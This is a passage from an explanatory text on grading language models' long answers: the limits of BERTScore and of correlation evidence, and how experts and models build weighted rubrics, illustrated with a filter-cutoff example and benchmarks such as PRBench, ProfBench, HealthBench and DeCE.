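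*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,055 free-text answers from fifteen models, each responding to 737 questions. Its main measure is a correctness score from two model graders, which compare each answer with an expert's reference. It reports BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore only as supporting evidence.

BERTScore hardly distinguished the models. It ranged from 0.699 to 0.717, while the correctness score ranged from 0.309 to 0.451. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Qwen2.5 72B both had a BERTScore of 0.712, but Gemini's correctness score was 0.447 and Qwen's was 0.340. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, Gemini got 90.5% right and Qwen got 67.2%.

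The small differences in BERTScore between models are still somewhat informative, because each model's score is an average over hundreds of answers. In the published results, the models' BERTScores and correctness scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.68. Some of this agreement is built in, because a quarter of the correctness score is a measure of embedding similarity. Average answer length had a higher correlation with correctness, 0.78, much as it did better than BERTScore with the experts' choices in 2023. Manrique and colleagues note that longer answers contain more correct content for the graders to credit, so part of the correlation with length may come from the way the correctness score works.

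The legal study also shows why a score that mainly tracks relevance is a poor substitute for a correctness score. An answer could address the question directly and still cite the wrong law. Every model scored high on a separate measure of relevance, but across individual answers that measure had a correlation of only 0.08 with correctness.

A simpler metric would suit some of these questions better. The ten hardest included questions about which judge wrote a ruling and which article of a 2022 law on conciliation covers a given matter. A wrong answer may differ from the reference by only one name or number, which would barely change its BERTScore. Searching the answer for the correct name or article number would catch most such errors, as exact match did on ASQA.

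### What a correlation can establish

The mix of test answers can greatly change how well a metric agrees with human judges. Suppose we test a metric on 100 pairs of answers to the filter question. In 80 pairs, a correct answer is paired with one about a different circuit, and the metric scores the correct answer higher 90% of the time. In the other 20, a reworded correct answer such as Answer B is paired with a near copy such as Answer A, and the metric scores the correct answer higher only 10% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%. If the proportions were reversed, the same metric's accuracy would be 26%.

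A reported correlation is therefore good evidence of how well a metric agrees with experts on similar answers to similar questions, but weak evidence for a new field or a new generation of models. As models improve, fewer of their wrong answers are likely to be off topic or badly written, and more comparisons will resemble the 20 difficult pairs. A metric that agreed well with experts a few years ago may no longer be adequate for newer answers.

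When we compare whole systems, averaging scores over many answers removes much of a metric's random error but none of its systematic error. If one system states its uncertainty and another always commits to a code, a metric that penalizes caution will favor the second system no matter how many answers we score. Before relying on an average, an evaluator should check whether the systems differ in the length and style of their answers or in how often they commit to an answer.

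A correlation between a metric's scores and expert judgments does not show why they agree. The metric may be detecting correct statements, or only length or relevance. Comparing the metric with a simple rule such as "choose the longer answer" helps to separate these explanations. If the metric does no better than the rule, its agreement with experts is weak evidence that it detects correctness.

Correlations with experts' overall preferences are even harder to interpret, because experts may choose an answer for its clarity. Xu and colleagues concluded that an overall score for a long answer is not meaningful and recommended evaluating qualities such as factuality and completeness separately. For a specialist question, someone who knows the field therefore has to decide which facts an answer must contain and which errors make it unacceptable.

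## How do experts build a rubric for their field?

A rubric puts an expert's decisions in writing before anyone grades an answer. For the filter question, an electronics engineer would write that a right answer gives a cutoff near 159 Hz and says that the filter weakens signals above that frequency. The engineer would also write that an error by a factor of a thousand is serious. The grader then checks each answer against these criteria instead of judging how closely it resembles a reference answer.

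### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

Rubrics come from schools, where teachers use them to grade essays and projects that have no answer key. Written criteria help different teachers grade alike and show students why they received their mark. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, adapts three forms from educational research. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade. An analytic rubric has a separate scale for each quality, such as accuracy or clarity. An atomic rubric is a list of statements that are each either true or false of the answer.

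Here is how each form might treat Answer C, which has the right cutoff but denies that the filter weakens signals above it.

| Form | What the grader decides | Possible result for Answer C |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | How good is the answer, from 1 to 5? | 2 |
| Analytic | How accurate is the number, from 0 to 5? How well does the answer describe the filter's behavior, from 0 to 5? | 5 and 0 |
| Atomic | Does the answer give a cutoff between 155 and 165 Hz? Does it state that the filter weakens signals above the cutoff? | Yes and no |

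A holistic grade takes little time, but a developer who sees only the 2 can't tell whether the number or the behavior was wrong, and another engineer might have given a 3. The analytic scores show which part was wrong, although graders still have to agree on the difference between a 3 and a 4. An atomic rubric requires the least judgment from the grader but takes the most work to write, because the expert has to foresee every fact worth checking.

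Analytic rubrics suit long reports, where the depth of an argument is hard to reduce to a yes or no. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses them for financial research reports. Each rubric divides 100 points among four to six dimensions, which are split into 12 to 16 finer ones. Finance experts draft the rubric, a language model helps refine it, and at least three other experts review the result.

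*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) combines two of the forms. It has 1,100 questions in law and finance and comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. Its 19,356 criteria are all yes-or-no statements, but each belongs to a category, such as legal accuracy, that evaluators can score separately. The survey by Chen and colleagues classes PRBench as analytic and HealthBench, a medical benchmark with the same kind of criteria, as atomic, so the labels are only approximate.

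### Choosing the experts and the questions

For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals, checked their résumés and tested them. The legal contributors all had law degrees, and the finance contributors needed a master's degree, a Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. Contributors in both fields wrote questions only on topics that matched their expertise. A degree alone would be weak evidence of competence in a particular topic, since a tax lawyer may know little about criminal procedure.

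*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA, used a smaller group of 38 people for 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The team generally looked for scientists with a doctorate from one of the world's top 100 universities, and for bankers and consultants with at least two years at a leading firm. Interviewers asked the scientists about their research and the bankers about past deals and the alternatives they had considered. Nobody could contribute more than five tasks, which limits how far one person's habits can shape the benchmark.

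The questions should resemble those that people in the field want answered. PRBench's contributors wrote questions that they or their colleagues would care about, or that clients had asked them, and the organizers discouraged exam-style problems. About 30% of the questions end a multi-turn conversation with a model, and for these the rubric covers only the last reply.

In one of the legal questions, a client in New Hampshire used a phone to record a police officer and now faces a charge of illegal wiretapping. The lawyer wants to know how best to fight the charge before trial. The question has to include the state because wiretapping laws differ from state to state. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their contributors to hint at the jurisdiction, partly to make the rubric less subjective.

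The filter question similarly omits what the filter's output connects to. If another 10 kΩ resistor sits across the capacitor, the cutoff doubles to about 318 Hz. Most engineers would assume that nothing is connected, but a careful expert would either add that assumption to the question or accept an answer that states a different one and calculates correctly from it.

Real questions often have to be rewritten before they can be graded. Li and colleagues started with 6,376 queries that employees of financial institutions had typed into an internal research tool. Many were too broad or vague to grade, so the researchers picked about 100 and rewrote them with the help of a language model. After adding tasks drawn from published reports and tasks that experts proposed, they had 218 candidates. At least three experts assessed each one, and 40 remained. The rewriting makes grading fairer, but the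 scores then measure how well a system answers clear questions, when its real users often ask unclear ones.

### Writing the criteria

The expert begins by listing what a right answer has to state. A first attempt for the filter might be "Gives the right cutoff frequency and explains what happens above it." Answers A and C would both fail this criterion, for opposite reasons, and so would an answer that got everything wrong. Splitting it in two lets the score distinguish them:

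- States a cutoff between 155 and 165 Hz.
- States that the filter weakens signals above the cutoff.

The expert also lists what an answer must not state. Without such criteria, an answer could include every required fact, add a dangerous falsehood and still get full marks. In PRBench, negative criteria also cover irrelevant material. For instance, the rubric for the wiretapping question deducts points for mentioning the case *State v. Gerring*.

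The physicians behind HealthBench also used negative criteria. OpenAI built the benchmark with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, and it has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a program that runs the benchmark, gives an example in which a woman with diabetes asks about starting insulin. An answer earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety but loses 8 for inventing clinical information.

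A general penalty, like the one for invented information, covers errors that nobody predicted, but the grader needs medical knowledge to apply it. A specific penalty, such as "states that signals above the cutoff pass unweakened", is easy to apply but catches only that error. An answer that meets both positive criteria would get full marks under our filter rubric even if it also claimed that the filter doubles the input voltage, because no criterion covers that claim.

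Experts can split a rubric into too many criteria. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that dividing a complex financial task into single facts can produce more than 1,000 criteria. In *FinProBench*, a benchmark of financial documents from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, they let one criterion cover a short list, for example 0 to 4 points for naming four measures of a fund's risk. When they calculate scores, however, they count a criterion as met once an answer earns half of its points, so an answer that names two of the measures gets the same credit as one that names all four.

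PRBench's rules require each criterion to test exactly one thing, but some of its criteria combine several. In a question about keeping a bank solvent during a liquidity crisis, one criterion gives 10 points for stating all four steps that should follow an early warning. An answer with three of the four steps gets none of those points. This all-or-nothing scoring would make sense if the steps worked only together. Otherwise, four smaller criteria would measure the answer more accurately.

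The criteria should not overlap, or an answer can gain or lose credit several times for the same point. PRBench also prohibits overlap, but its wiretapping rubric shows how difficult the rule is to follow. Three criteria, all in the highest class of importance, give credit for arguing that the officer could not reasonably expect privacy in the driveway. They differ in detail, but most answers that meet one will probably meet the others, so the argument has about three times the influence on the score that the rubric's author may have intended.

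Each criterion must also make sense on its own. In ProfBench, the model grader receives the answer and one criterion, but not the question. If the criterion were "States the correct cutoff frequency", the grader would have to work out the frequency itself, while "States a cutoff between 155 and 165 Hz" includes the range to check against. A reviewer sent back one physics rubric because several criteria relied on symbols that only earlier criteria had defined.

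### Tolerances and acceptable alternatives

Numerical criteria need a tolerance because experts round differently. The filter's exact cutoff is 159.15 Hz. A range of 155 to 165 Hz accepts both the reference's "159" and Answer B's "roughly 160". Someone who rounds π to 3 gets 167 Hz and fails, although this error is smaller than the manufacturing tolerance of many capacitors. An instructor checking the arithmetic might keep the narrow range, while an engineer who only needs a working circuit might widen it.

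A tolerance should still exclude the results of likely mistakes. One of ProfBench's chemistry tasks asks how much sodium hydroxide solution to add to a mixture of two acids, in one part to reach a pH of 7 and in another to neutralize both acids completely. For the pH of 7, the rubric accepts 0.11938 liters, plus or minus 0.001. Complete neutralization takes 0.120 liters, which is within that range, even though the rubric gives the pH at that point as about 9.05. An answer that confuses the two points would therefore pass this criterion, unless the grader looked beyond the number. A tolerance of 0.0003 liters would have excluded the 0.120 figure.

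The criterion also has to allow for correct answers in a different form. A cutoff of 1,000 radians per second is right, but a grader who applied "between 155 and 165 Hz" literally would reject it. The expert can list the equivalent ranges, 974 to 1,037 radians per second and 0.155 to 0.165 kHz. For the second criterion, the list might include "attenuates", "reduces" and "the output falls".

Professional questions often have several good answers that are not equivalent. PRBench handles this with criteria such as "at least two of the following", followed by a list of acceptable measures. One criterion in the bank question requires at least three numerical warning signs and gives six examples, including a low share of top-quality assets and a large backlog of payments. The list is easy to check against, but whether an expert gets credit for a sound sign that isn't on it depends on whether the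 grader treats the list as examples or as the only acceptable options.

### Assigning the weights

Not all facts matter equally, so most rubrics give each criterion a weight. PRBench sets each weight by first choosing one of six levels and then an exact whole number within that level. Akyürek and colleagues introduced the levels to make the weights more consistent.

| Weight | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
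| 8 to 10 | Critically important | Without it, the answer fails to address the question adequately |
| 4 to 7 | Important | It adds depth, accuracy or completeness |
| 1 to 3 | Slightly important | It is a useful extra |
| −1 to −3 | Slightly detrimental | It is a small fault or digression |
| −4 to −7 | Detrimental | It weakens an answer that is still broadly valid |
| −8 to −10 | Critically detrimental | It makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

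Each criterion also belongs to a category developed with experts from the field. Law and finance share four categories: handling uncertainty, practical utility, supplemental insight and following instructions. Law adds legal accuracy, applying the law to the facts, correct procedure, and disclosing risks and ethical limits. Finance adds financial accuracy, disclosing risks and regulations, and whether another professional could check the work. Category scores matter because two systems with similar total scores can differ widely within a category. For example, a firm that files court documents would care more about procedure than about supplemental insight.

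ProfBench has only positive weights, from 1 for an additional detail to 4 for a critical point, and about half of its criteria have a weight of 3. FinProBench uses weights of 1, 2, 3 and 5, plus penalties for catastrophic failures. Only the proportions between weights affect the score, since doubling every weight in a rubric leaves it unchanged.

### Calculating the score

The grader marks which criteria the answer meets, where "meeting" a negative criterion means making the error it describes. The score is then

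score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of all positive weights

with any negative result raised to zero. For the filter question, let the cutoff be worth 6 points and the weakening above it 4, with a penalty of 5 for each of the two serious errors.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a cutoff between 155 and 165 Hz | +6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
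| States that the filter weakens signals above the cutoff | +4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| States a cutoff of the wrong order of magnitude | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| States that signals above the cutoff pass unweakened | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| **Total** | | −1 | 10 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0%** | **100%** | **10%** |

Under the rubric, Answer B gets full marks despite its BLEU score of 0, while Answers A and C, with BLEU scores of 0.76 and 0.86, score close to zero. This happens because the expert has put their knowledge into the criteria, which specify the right number and note that "not" would reverse the meaning. The grader only has to find these points in the text.

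A model's score depends on whether the floor of zero applies to each answer or only to the model's average. PRBench and HealthBench apply it only to the average, so Answer A would count as −10%. A model that gave these three answers to three equally weighted questions would average 33%, compared with 37% if each answer had its own floor. A floor on each answer would also give Answer A, which could mislead a reader, the same score as a blank page.

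The wording of the criteria can also change the score. If we replace the two penalties with rewards of 5 points each, for *not* giving a wrong order of magnitude and for *not* claiming that signals pass unweakened, the rubric still tests the same four things, but the positive weights now add up to 20. Answer A gets 9 points, or 45%, Answer C gets 55%, and a blank page gets 50%. For this reason, Akyürek and colleagues tell their rubric writers to word every criterion as something the answer contains.

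They do use another formula to compare models within a category, because some questions have only penalties in a given category, which leaves no positive weights to divide by. It moves the scale so that the worst possible answer scores 0 and the best scores 1:

normalized score = (sum of weights met + sum of penalties) / (sum of positive weights + sum of penalties)

where the penalties count as positive numbers. In the filter rubric they add up to 10, so Answer A gets (−1 + 10) / (10 + 10), or 45%, the same as with the reworded criteria. Scores from the two formulas are therefore not comparable, and a published rubric score means little unless the formula comes with it.

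### Who chooses the weights, and how much they matter

In PRBench, the professional who wrote a question also wrote its criteria and chose their weights, and another expert then reviewed the work. The filter weights are only an illustration, and other engineers could defend quite different ones.

| Weights for cutoff, weakening, wrong magnitude, "unweakened" | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
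| +6, +4, −5, −5 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| +6, +4, no penalties | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| +8, +2, −8, −2 (for someone designing a circuit) | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| +3, +7, −2, −8 (for a beginner) | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Answer B gets 100% in every row because it meets every positive criterion and makes neither error. Changing the weights affects only the scores of partly right answers, and it can reverse their order. Answer C ranks above Answer A with the designer's weights but below it with the beginner's. Readers can see which weights a rubric uses, but they can't tell from the rubric whether those weights are correct.

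The rubric also penalizes Answer A twice for one error, since the answer misses the 6 points for the cutoff and then loses 5 more for the wrong magnitude. Read strictly, PRBench's rule against overlap forbids this, but the second penalty makes sense here because someone who trusts Answer A will build the wrong circuit. An answer that gives no cutoff gets 40%, and a reader would at least notice that the number was missing.

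In long rubrics, each weight has little influence on the score. PRBench's bank question has 17 criteria, all positive, worth 124 points in total. One gives 10 points for the correct formula for the liquidity ratio, which is the subject of the question. An answer that got only this wrong would still score 92%. An answer with the wrong formula would probably fail other criteria as well, but the scoring doesn't guarantee it. An expert who considers an error fatal can give it a penalty as large as all the positive weights together. In the filter rubric, a penalty of 10 for each of the two errors would keep any answer with either one at or below zero.

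Different professions may also use the scale differently. PRBench's lawyers chose weights near the two ends more often than its finance experts did, which may reflect the subject or just habit. This could explain some of the difference between a model's scores in law and in finance. Evaluators can check by recalculating the results with equal weights. If two systems change places, the comparison depends on the experts' weights, and the evaluator should report both results.

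### Trying the rubric on real answers

Experts usually discover what is wrong with a rubric when they apply it. ProfBench required its experts to grade three answers to the task they had written, from OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1, and to explain each yes-or-no grade. The answers met between 45% and 52% of the criteria on average, which left plenty of room to distinguish better answers from worse ones. A criterion that every answer meets, or that none does, doesn't help compare those answers, but it may be worth keeping because later models could behave differently.

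Suppose one of the test answers to the filter question is "1000 Hz; signals above that are attenuated." The model has left 2π out of the formula, so the cutoff is about six times too high. Engineers may disagree about whether that is the wrong order of magnitude. One may say it is, because 159 is in the hundreds and 1000 is in the thousands, and give the answer 0%. Another may count only errors of a factor of ten or more, and give it 40%. A test answer of "1,000 radians per second" would show that the original range lacks a unit. After both tests, the rubric might read as follows.

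- **+6:** States a cutoff between 155 and 165 Hz, or the equivalent in another unit, such as 974 to 1,037 radians per second.
- **+4:** States in any wording that the filter weakens signals above the cutoff.
- **−5:** States a cutoff that is at least ten times too high or too low.
- **−5:** States that signals above the cutoff pass unweakened.

The scores of Answers A, B and C stay the same, and "1000 Hz" now gets 40% from any grader who applies the rubric as written. If the expert thinks that is too generous for a common mistake, they can add a separate penalty for leaving out 2π.

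Some of the answers used to test a rubric should be of known quality. FinProBench requires a rubric to score a professional's document differently from a deliberately damaged version or a weaker document written by a model. Wang and colleagues point out that if the criteria come from the professional's own document, that document is almost certain to score highest, so for their main comparison they used criteria drawn from other documents of the same kind. The professionals' documents then averaged 73.7 out of 100, and those of three AI systems averaged between 69.6 and 70.3. With only 20 tasks, the difference is within the margin of error.

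### Review by another expert

A rubric's author can easily overlook an unstated assumption or a valid alternative, so another expert should read it. In PRBench, a colleague from the same field edits and comments on each task, and a program checks whether the criteria follow the rules. ProfBench's reviewers could return the question, the rubric or the grading several times before approving it. During the project, they marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. This proportion is high given that the specialists who wrote the criteria had passed an interview and a test, which suggests that one expert's first draft is a poor basis for grading.

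For PRBench, experts who had not written the tasks reviewed the finished rubrics. They judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and gave a short reason. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, which leaves about one disputed criterion per question, since the average rubric has between 17 and 18.

The result is good evidence that few of the criteria contain outright errors. It is much weaker evidence that the rubrics are complete, because the reviewers only judged the criteria they were shown, and people accept a reasonable statement more readily than they come up with it themselves. The reviewers also weren't asked about the exact weights. A harder test would be to have two experts independently write rubrics for the same question, then compare how the rubrics score the same answers.

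### Starting from professional documents

This work is expensive. Each ProfBench task took its author about 10 to 20 hours, including writing the question and rubric and grading three answers. For 80 tasks, that is about 800 to 1,600 hours, not counting the reviewers' time. In their survey, Chen and colleagues consider cost the main limitation of expert-written rubrics.

FinProBench reduces the work by starting from documents that professionals have already produced. Its developers collected 1,723 of them from public sources in China, covering 57 financial occupations with at least 20 documents each. Language models read the documents for an occupation and record features such as how each one is organized and which risks it discloses. Standards that appear in at least 60% of the documents become criteria for every task in that occupation. On average, 64.7% of a task's criteria come from this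 shared set, and only the rest have to be new. Wang and colleagues estimate that this cuts the work from about four hours per task to about 35 minutes.

| | PRBench | ProfBench | HealthBench | FinProBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Law and finance | Physics, chemistry, finance and consulting | Medicine | Finance |
| Questions or tasks | 1,100 | 80 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Criteria for each | 10 to 30 | 15 to 59 | About 10 on average | 38 to 49 |
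| Source of the criteria | 182 professionals | 38 specialists | 262 physicians | Models working from professional documents |

The documents seem to help most in specialized occupations. Wang and colleagues compared their criteria with ones that a model wrote from the task description alone, and measured what share of the standards in a separate set of documents each list covered. For 30 occupations whose documents are common on the internet, their criteria covered 90.7% of the standards and the model's covered 89.2%. For 27 more specialized occupations, the figures were 99.1% and 78.0%. Professionals may follow such standards without writing them down as rules, so a task description would not mention them.

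However, a standard that appears in most documents reflects common practice, which is not always good practice. If two-thirds of the published notes on filters ignored the effect of the load, the method would not produce a criterion for it, even though an expert might consider that omission the most important error to look for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no independent practitioners checked their criteria. The 35 minutes is also an estimate that may leave out tasks included in ProfBench's 10 to 20 hours, so the two figures don't show how much expert time the method would save if specialists reviewed every rubric.

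## Can criteria be drawn from a reference answer or written by a model?

Experts can spend hours on the rubric for a single question, while a developer may want to test a system on thousands. Many organizations already have expert-approved reference answers, and a language model can turn each one into a list of criteria. These criteria work fairly well for checking whether an answer is complete. A model can also write criteria from the question alone, but those are less reliable and can make grading worse than using no rubric.

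### Turning a reference answer into criteria

*Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes DeCE, a method that the legal publisher Thomson Reuters developed because a lawyer can need about 45 minutes to check one answer thoroughly. DeCE relies on reference answers that lawyers have divided into "Required Information", which a complete answer must include, and "Helpful Information", which adds supporting cases.

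A model grader then calculates two scores. For recall, it turns the Required Information into criteria and marks which ones the candidate meets. For precision, it splits the candidate into separate claims and checks whether the full reference answer supports each one.

recall = criteria met / all criteria

precision = claims supported / all claims

ROUGE and BLEU use the same two fractions, but they count n-grams instead of facts.

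One of the published examples concerns the expert affidavits that a patient needs for a malpractice case in Minnesota. The reference answer yields four criteria. One is that the patient must serve the first affidavit with the summons. The candidate meets three of the four, so its recall is 0.75. It makes six claims, of which the reference supports four, so its precision is 0.67. Yu and colleagues combine the two in an F2 score, which is the F formula from ROUGE-L with β = 2:

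F2 = 5PR / (R + 4P) = 5 × 0.67 × 0.75 / (0.75 + 4 × 0.67) = 0.73

F2 gives recall more weight. If precision had been 0.75 and recall 0.67, the score would have been 0.68.

The reference answer about the filter yields two criteria, one for the cutoff and one for the weakening above it. DeCE would probably score these answers as follows.

| Answer | Criteria met | Claims supported | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
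| Answer A (wrong unit) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Answer B (correct) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.91 |
| Answer C (wrong behavior) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| "Signals above the cutoff are attenuated." | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0.56 |
| The reference, followed by "It also doubles the input voltage." | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.91 |

Answer B now ranks well above Answers A and C, which it did not under BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore. However, the last answer gets the same score as Answer B, even though its extra claim is false and Answer B's is the correct formula, because the reference contains neither claim. A wrong cutoff is also penalized only slightly more than a missing one. The gap between those two cases is much larger under the expert rubric for this question.

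### How closely DeCE matches lawyers

Four American legal experts, each with at least ten years' experience, evaluated 100 answers from five models to 20 randomly chosen questions. They judged which criteria each answer met and whether its content was accurate and relevant, and these judgments produced a human F2 score. In a separate exercise, the experts gave each of 224 GPT-4o answers an overall grade from 0 to 4. The table shows Pearson's correlation with each kind of judgment.

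| | Lawyers' F2 | Lawyers' overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Model grader giving a single score | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | 0.34 |

DeCE leads by a wide margin in the first column, which is the paper's main result, but the single-score grader does better in the second. Each method agreed best with lawyers who used its own format. The 0.78 is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a list of criteria much as a lawyer does, but weaker evidence that the resulting score matches a lawyer's overall opinion. The experts probably used the same list as the model. If so, a requirement missing from the list would be missing from both scores and would not lower the correlation.

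The sample is also small. With 100 independent answers, a correlation of 0.78 would have a 95% range of about 0.69 to 0.85. The true range is probably wider because the answers cover only 20 questions. Only one expert judged each answer, so the study can't show how often two lawyers would have agreed.

DeCE's advantage comes mostly from recall. Its precision scores correlated with the lawyers' at 0.69, the same as those of GPTScore, a model grader that uses general criteria. For recall, the correlations were 0.80 for DeCE, 0.56 for GPTScore, and 0.39 for RAGChecker, which splits both texts into claims and weights them equally. Identifying the points the lawyers considered essential seems to explain DeCE's higher recall correlation.

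Yu and colleagues also had legal experts review all 979 criteria that the model had extracted for 224 questions. The experts left 855 unchanged, modified 117 (11.95%), rejected 7 and added 20. This is a low rate of correction for automatic extraction, although 45.5% of the questions needed at least one change. One criterion originally required either of two named cases, and the reviewer also allowed "another relevant case" on the same principle. Without that change, a lawyer who cited a different valid precedent would have lost credit.

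Precision has the same problem, and reviewing the criteria does not fix it. If an answer cites a valid authority that the reference omits, the citation counts as an unsupported claim. The reference supported only about 42% of the claims in a typical Gemini 2.5 Pro answer, yet the single-score grader gave 71% of Gemini's answers its top grade, which requires an answer to be fully correct. A smaller model trained on legal texts had higher precision, about 50%, but only 17% of its answers got the top grade. Many of Gemini's unsupported claims were therefore probably true. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that experts review recurring claims and add the valid ones to the reference.

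### Checking claims without a reference answer

LeMAJ avoids this problem by checking claims against a source document. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review an answer about a contract. The lawyers typically compared each statement with the contract and then looked for omissions. LeMAJ has a model do the same by splitting the answer into "legal data points", labelling each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adding any important missing points.

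correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)

recall = correct / (correct + missing)

One example question is about a contract's payment terms. LeMAJ labels two statements in the answer correct and a third, that an order form may set different terms, irrelevant. It also lists one omission, that late payment can lead to a suspension of services. Correctness is 2/2, while precision and recall are both 2/3. Someone who has to pay the invoice might well consider the statement about the order form relevant.

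Lawyers also disagree about what a client needs to know, even when they judge an answer's claims separately. When two lawyers graded 150 answers on a five-point scale, they gave the same correctness grade 77% of the time and the same relevance grade 53% of the time. When they labeled individual claims instead, agreement on correctness rose to 88%, but agreement on relevance was still only 54%.

LeMAJ's correctness scores correlated with lawyers' scores at 0.70 on public contracts and 0.26 on the company's own. The public set included 20 wrong or partly wrong answers that the researchers had written because the models made so few errors. Deliberate errors may be easier to find than real ones, and they spread out the scores, which tends to raise a correlation. LeMAJ's 0.26 was still higher than BERTScore's 0.16, even though BERTScore used a reference answer.

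The results of any claim-based method also depend on how it splits the text into claims. On one dataset, lawyers found 2,144 data points and LeMAJ found 1,964. Different splits caused 34 of the 212 labeling errors that Enguehard and colleagues examined. The effect can be large in a short answer. If a grader treated Answer A as one claim instead of two, the answer's precision would be 0, and its F2 score under DeCE would fall from 0.50 to 0.

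The filter question has no accompanying document to check answers against. Without a reference answer, a grader would have to calculate the cutoff frequency itself, and if it left out the 2π, it would mark "1000 Hz" correct and Answer B wrong.

### Writing criteria from the question alone

A model that writes a rubric from the question alone must either work out the answer first or write a vague criterion such as "States the correct cutoff frequency".

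*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared rubrics written by Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. In one conversation, a woman in labor at a rural health post asks what to do about complications. The physicians' criteria award points for advising her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, and deduct points for recommending maneuvers that a woman in labor could not perform on herself. The model's criteria were sensible but general, such as listing warning signs and arranging a transfer.

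A more basic fault in the model's rubric is that all five of its negative criteria deduct points for good behavior. One deducts 5 points from an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management" without professional care. The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so an answer that did everything right would score 0. This kind of error may help explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.04 under the model's rubrics and 0.37 under the physicians' own.

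RubricRAG reduces these problems by searching for similar questions that already have expert rubrics and showing them to the model as examples. With 20 examples, the physicians' answers averaged 0.41, close to their average under the expert rubrics. The criteria became more specific but overlapped more. For the woman in labor, one criterion gives 10 points for advising an emergency transfer and another deducts 10 for failing to stress it. The method also needs a collection of expert rubrics in the same field, which many specialties lack.

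Using a poor rubric can be worse than using none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better answer in 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Rubric | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% |
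| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% |
| Refined with the researchers' method | 73.3% |

The accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B dropped similarly, from 57.4% without a rubric to 41.5% with one written from the question alone. An accuracy below 50% could mean that the criteria often favored the wrong answer, or that vague criteria produced many ties and the scoring counted ties as errors. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may write better rubrics.

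The refinement method starts with criteria based on eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, a model splits it into more detailed ones. The method then discards criteria that repeat others or that favor a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

Removing repetition matters because overlapping criteria add little information. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance of choosing the wrong answer, which shrinks as the evidence from the criteria grows. If m equally weighted criteria are equally informative, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the evidence grows in proportion to

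m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Ten criteria with independent errors provide ten times as much evidence as one. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, ten criteria provide only 1.8 times as much evidence as one, and twenty provide 1.9 times as much.

The splitting rule could be a problem for technical questions. If all eight sample answers give 159 Hz, the method will split the cutoff criterion into finer points, such as whether the answer shows the formula. These points distinguish the sample answers better, but the rubric may then give less weight to the cutoff frequency itself, which matters most.

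*OpenRubrics* (2025) instead has a model write criteria that explain why one answer was preferred to another, and keeps only those consistent with the recorded preference. If people chose the more coherent answer and ignored a factual error, the criteria are likely to reward coherence and not penalize the error.

### Human and model rubrics compared

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between human and model rubrics. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers in which superficial features often make the worse answer look better, and experts wrote yes-or-no criteria for each pair. Graders did considerably better with the human rubrics than with those written by leading models. The experts based their criteria strictly on the instructions in each task, so the result mainly shows that models overlook explicit requirements, and is weaker evidence about whether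 they know enough electronics or law.

*APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a compromise in which experts write general criteria once and a model adapts the relevant ones to each question. Physicians wrote 50 criteria for medicine, and doctoral students wrote 103 for mathematics. For the filter question, an expert might write "gives the result in the right units", and the model would have to add the number.

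The researchers trained a model by rewarding it for meeting the rubrics' criteria. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model scored 41.6% with the expert-based rubrics and 33.0% with rubrics written separately for each question. Rewarding only correct final answers gave 37.8%, so the separately written rubrics did worse than no rubric here too. On HealthBench, the model scored 50.5 with the expert-based rubrics and 47.3 with the separately written ones. However, the separately written rubrics came from other projects, so the experts' involvement may not be the only difference between the two sets.

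### Common faults in rubrics

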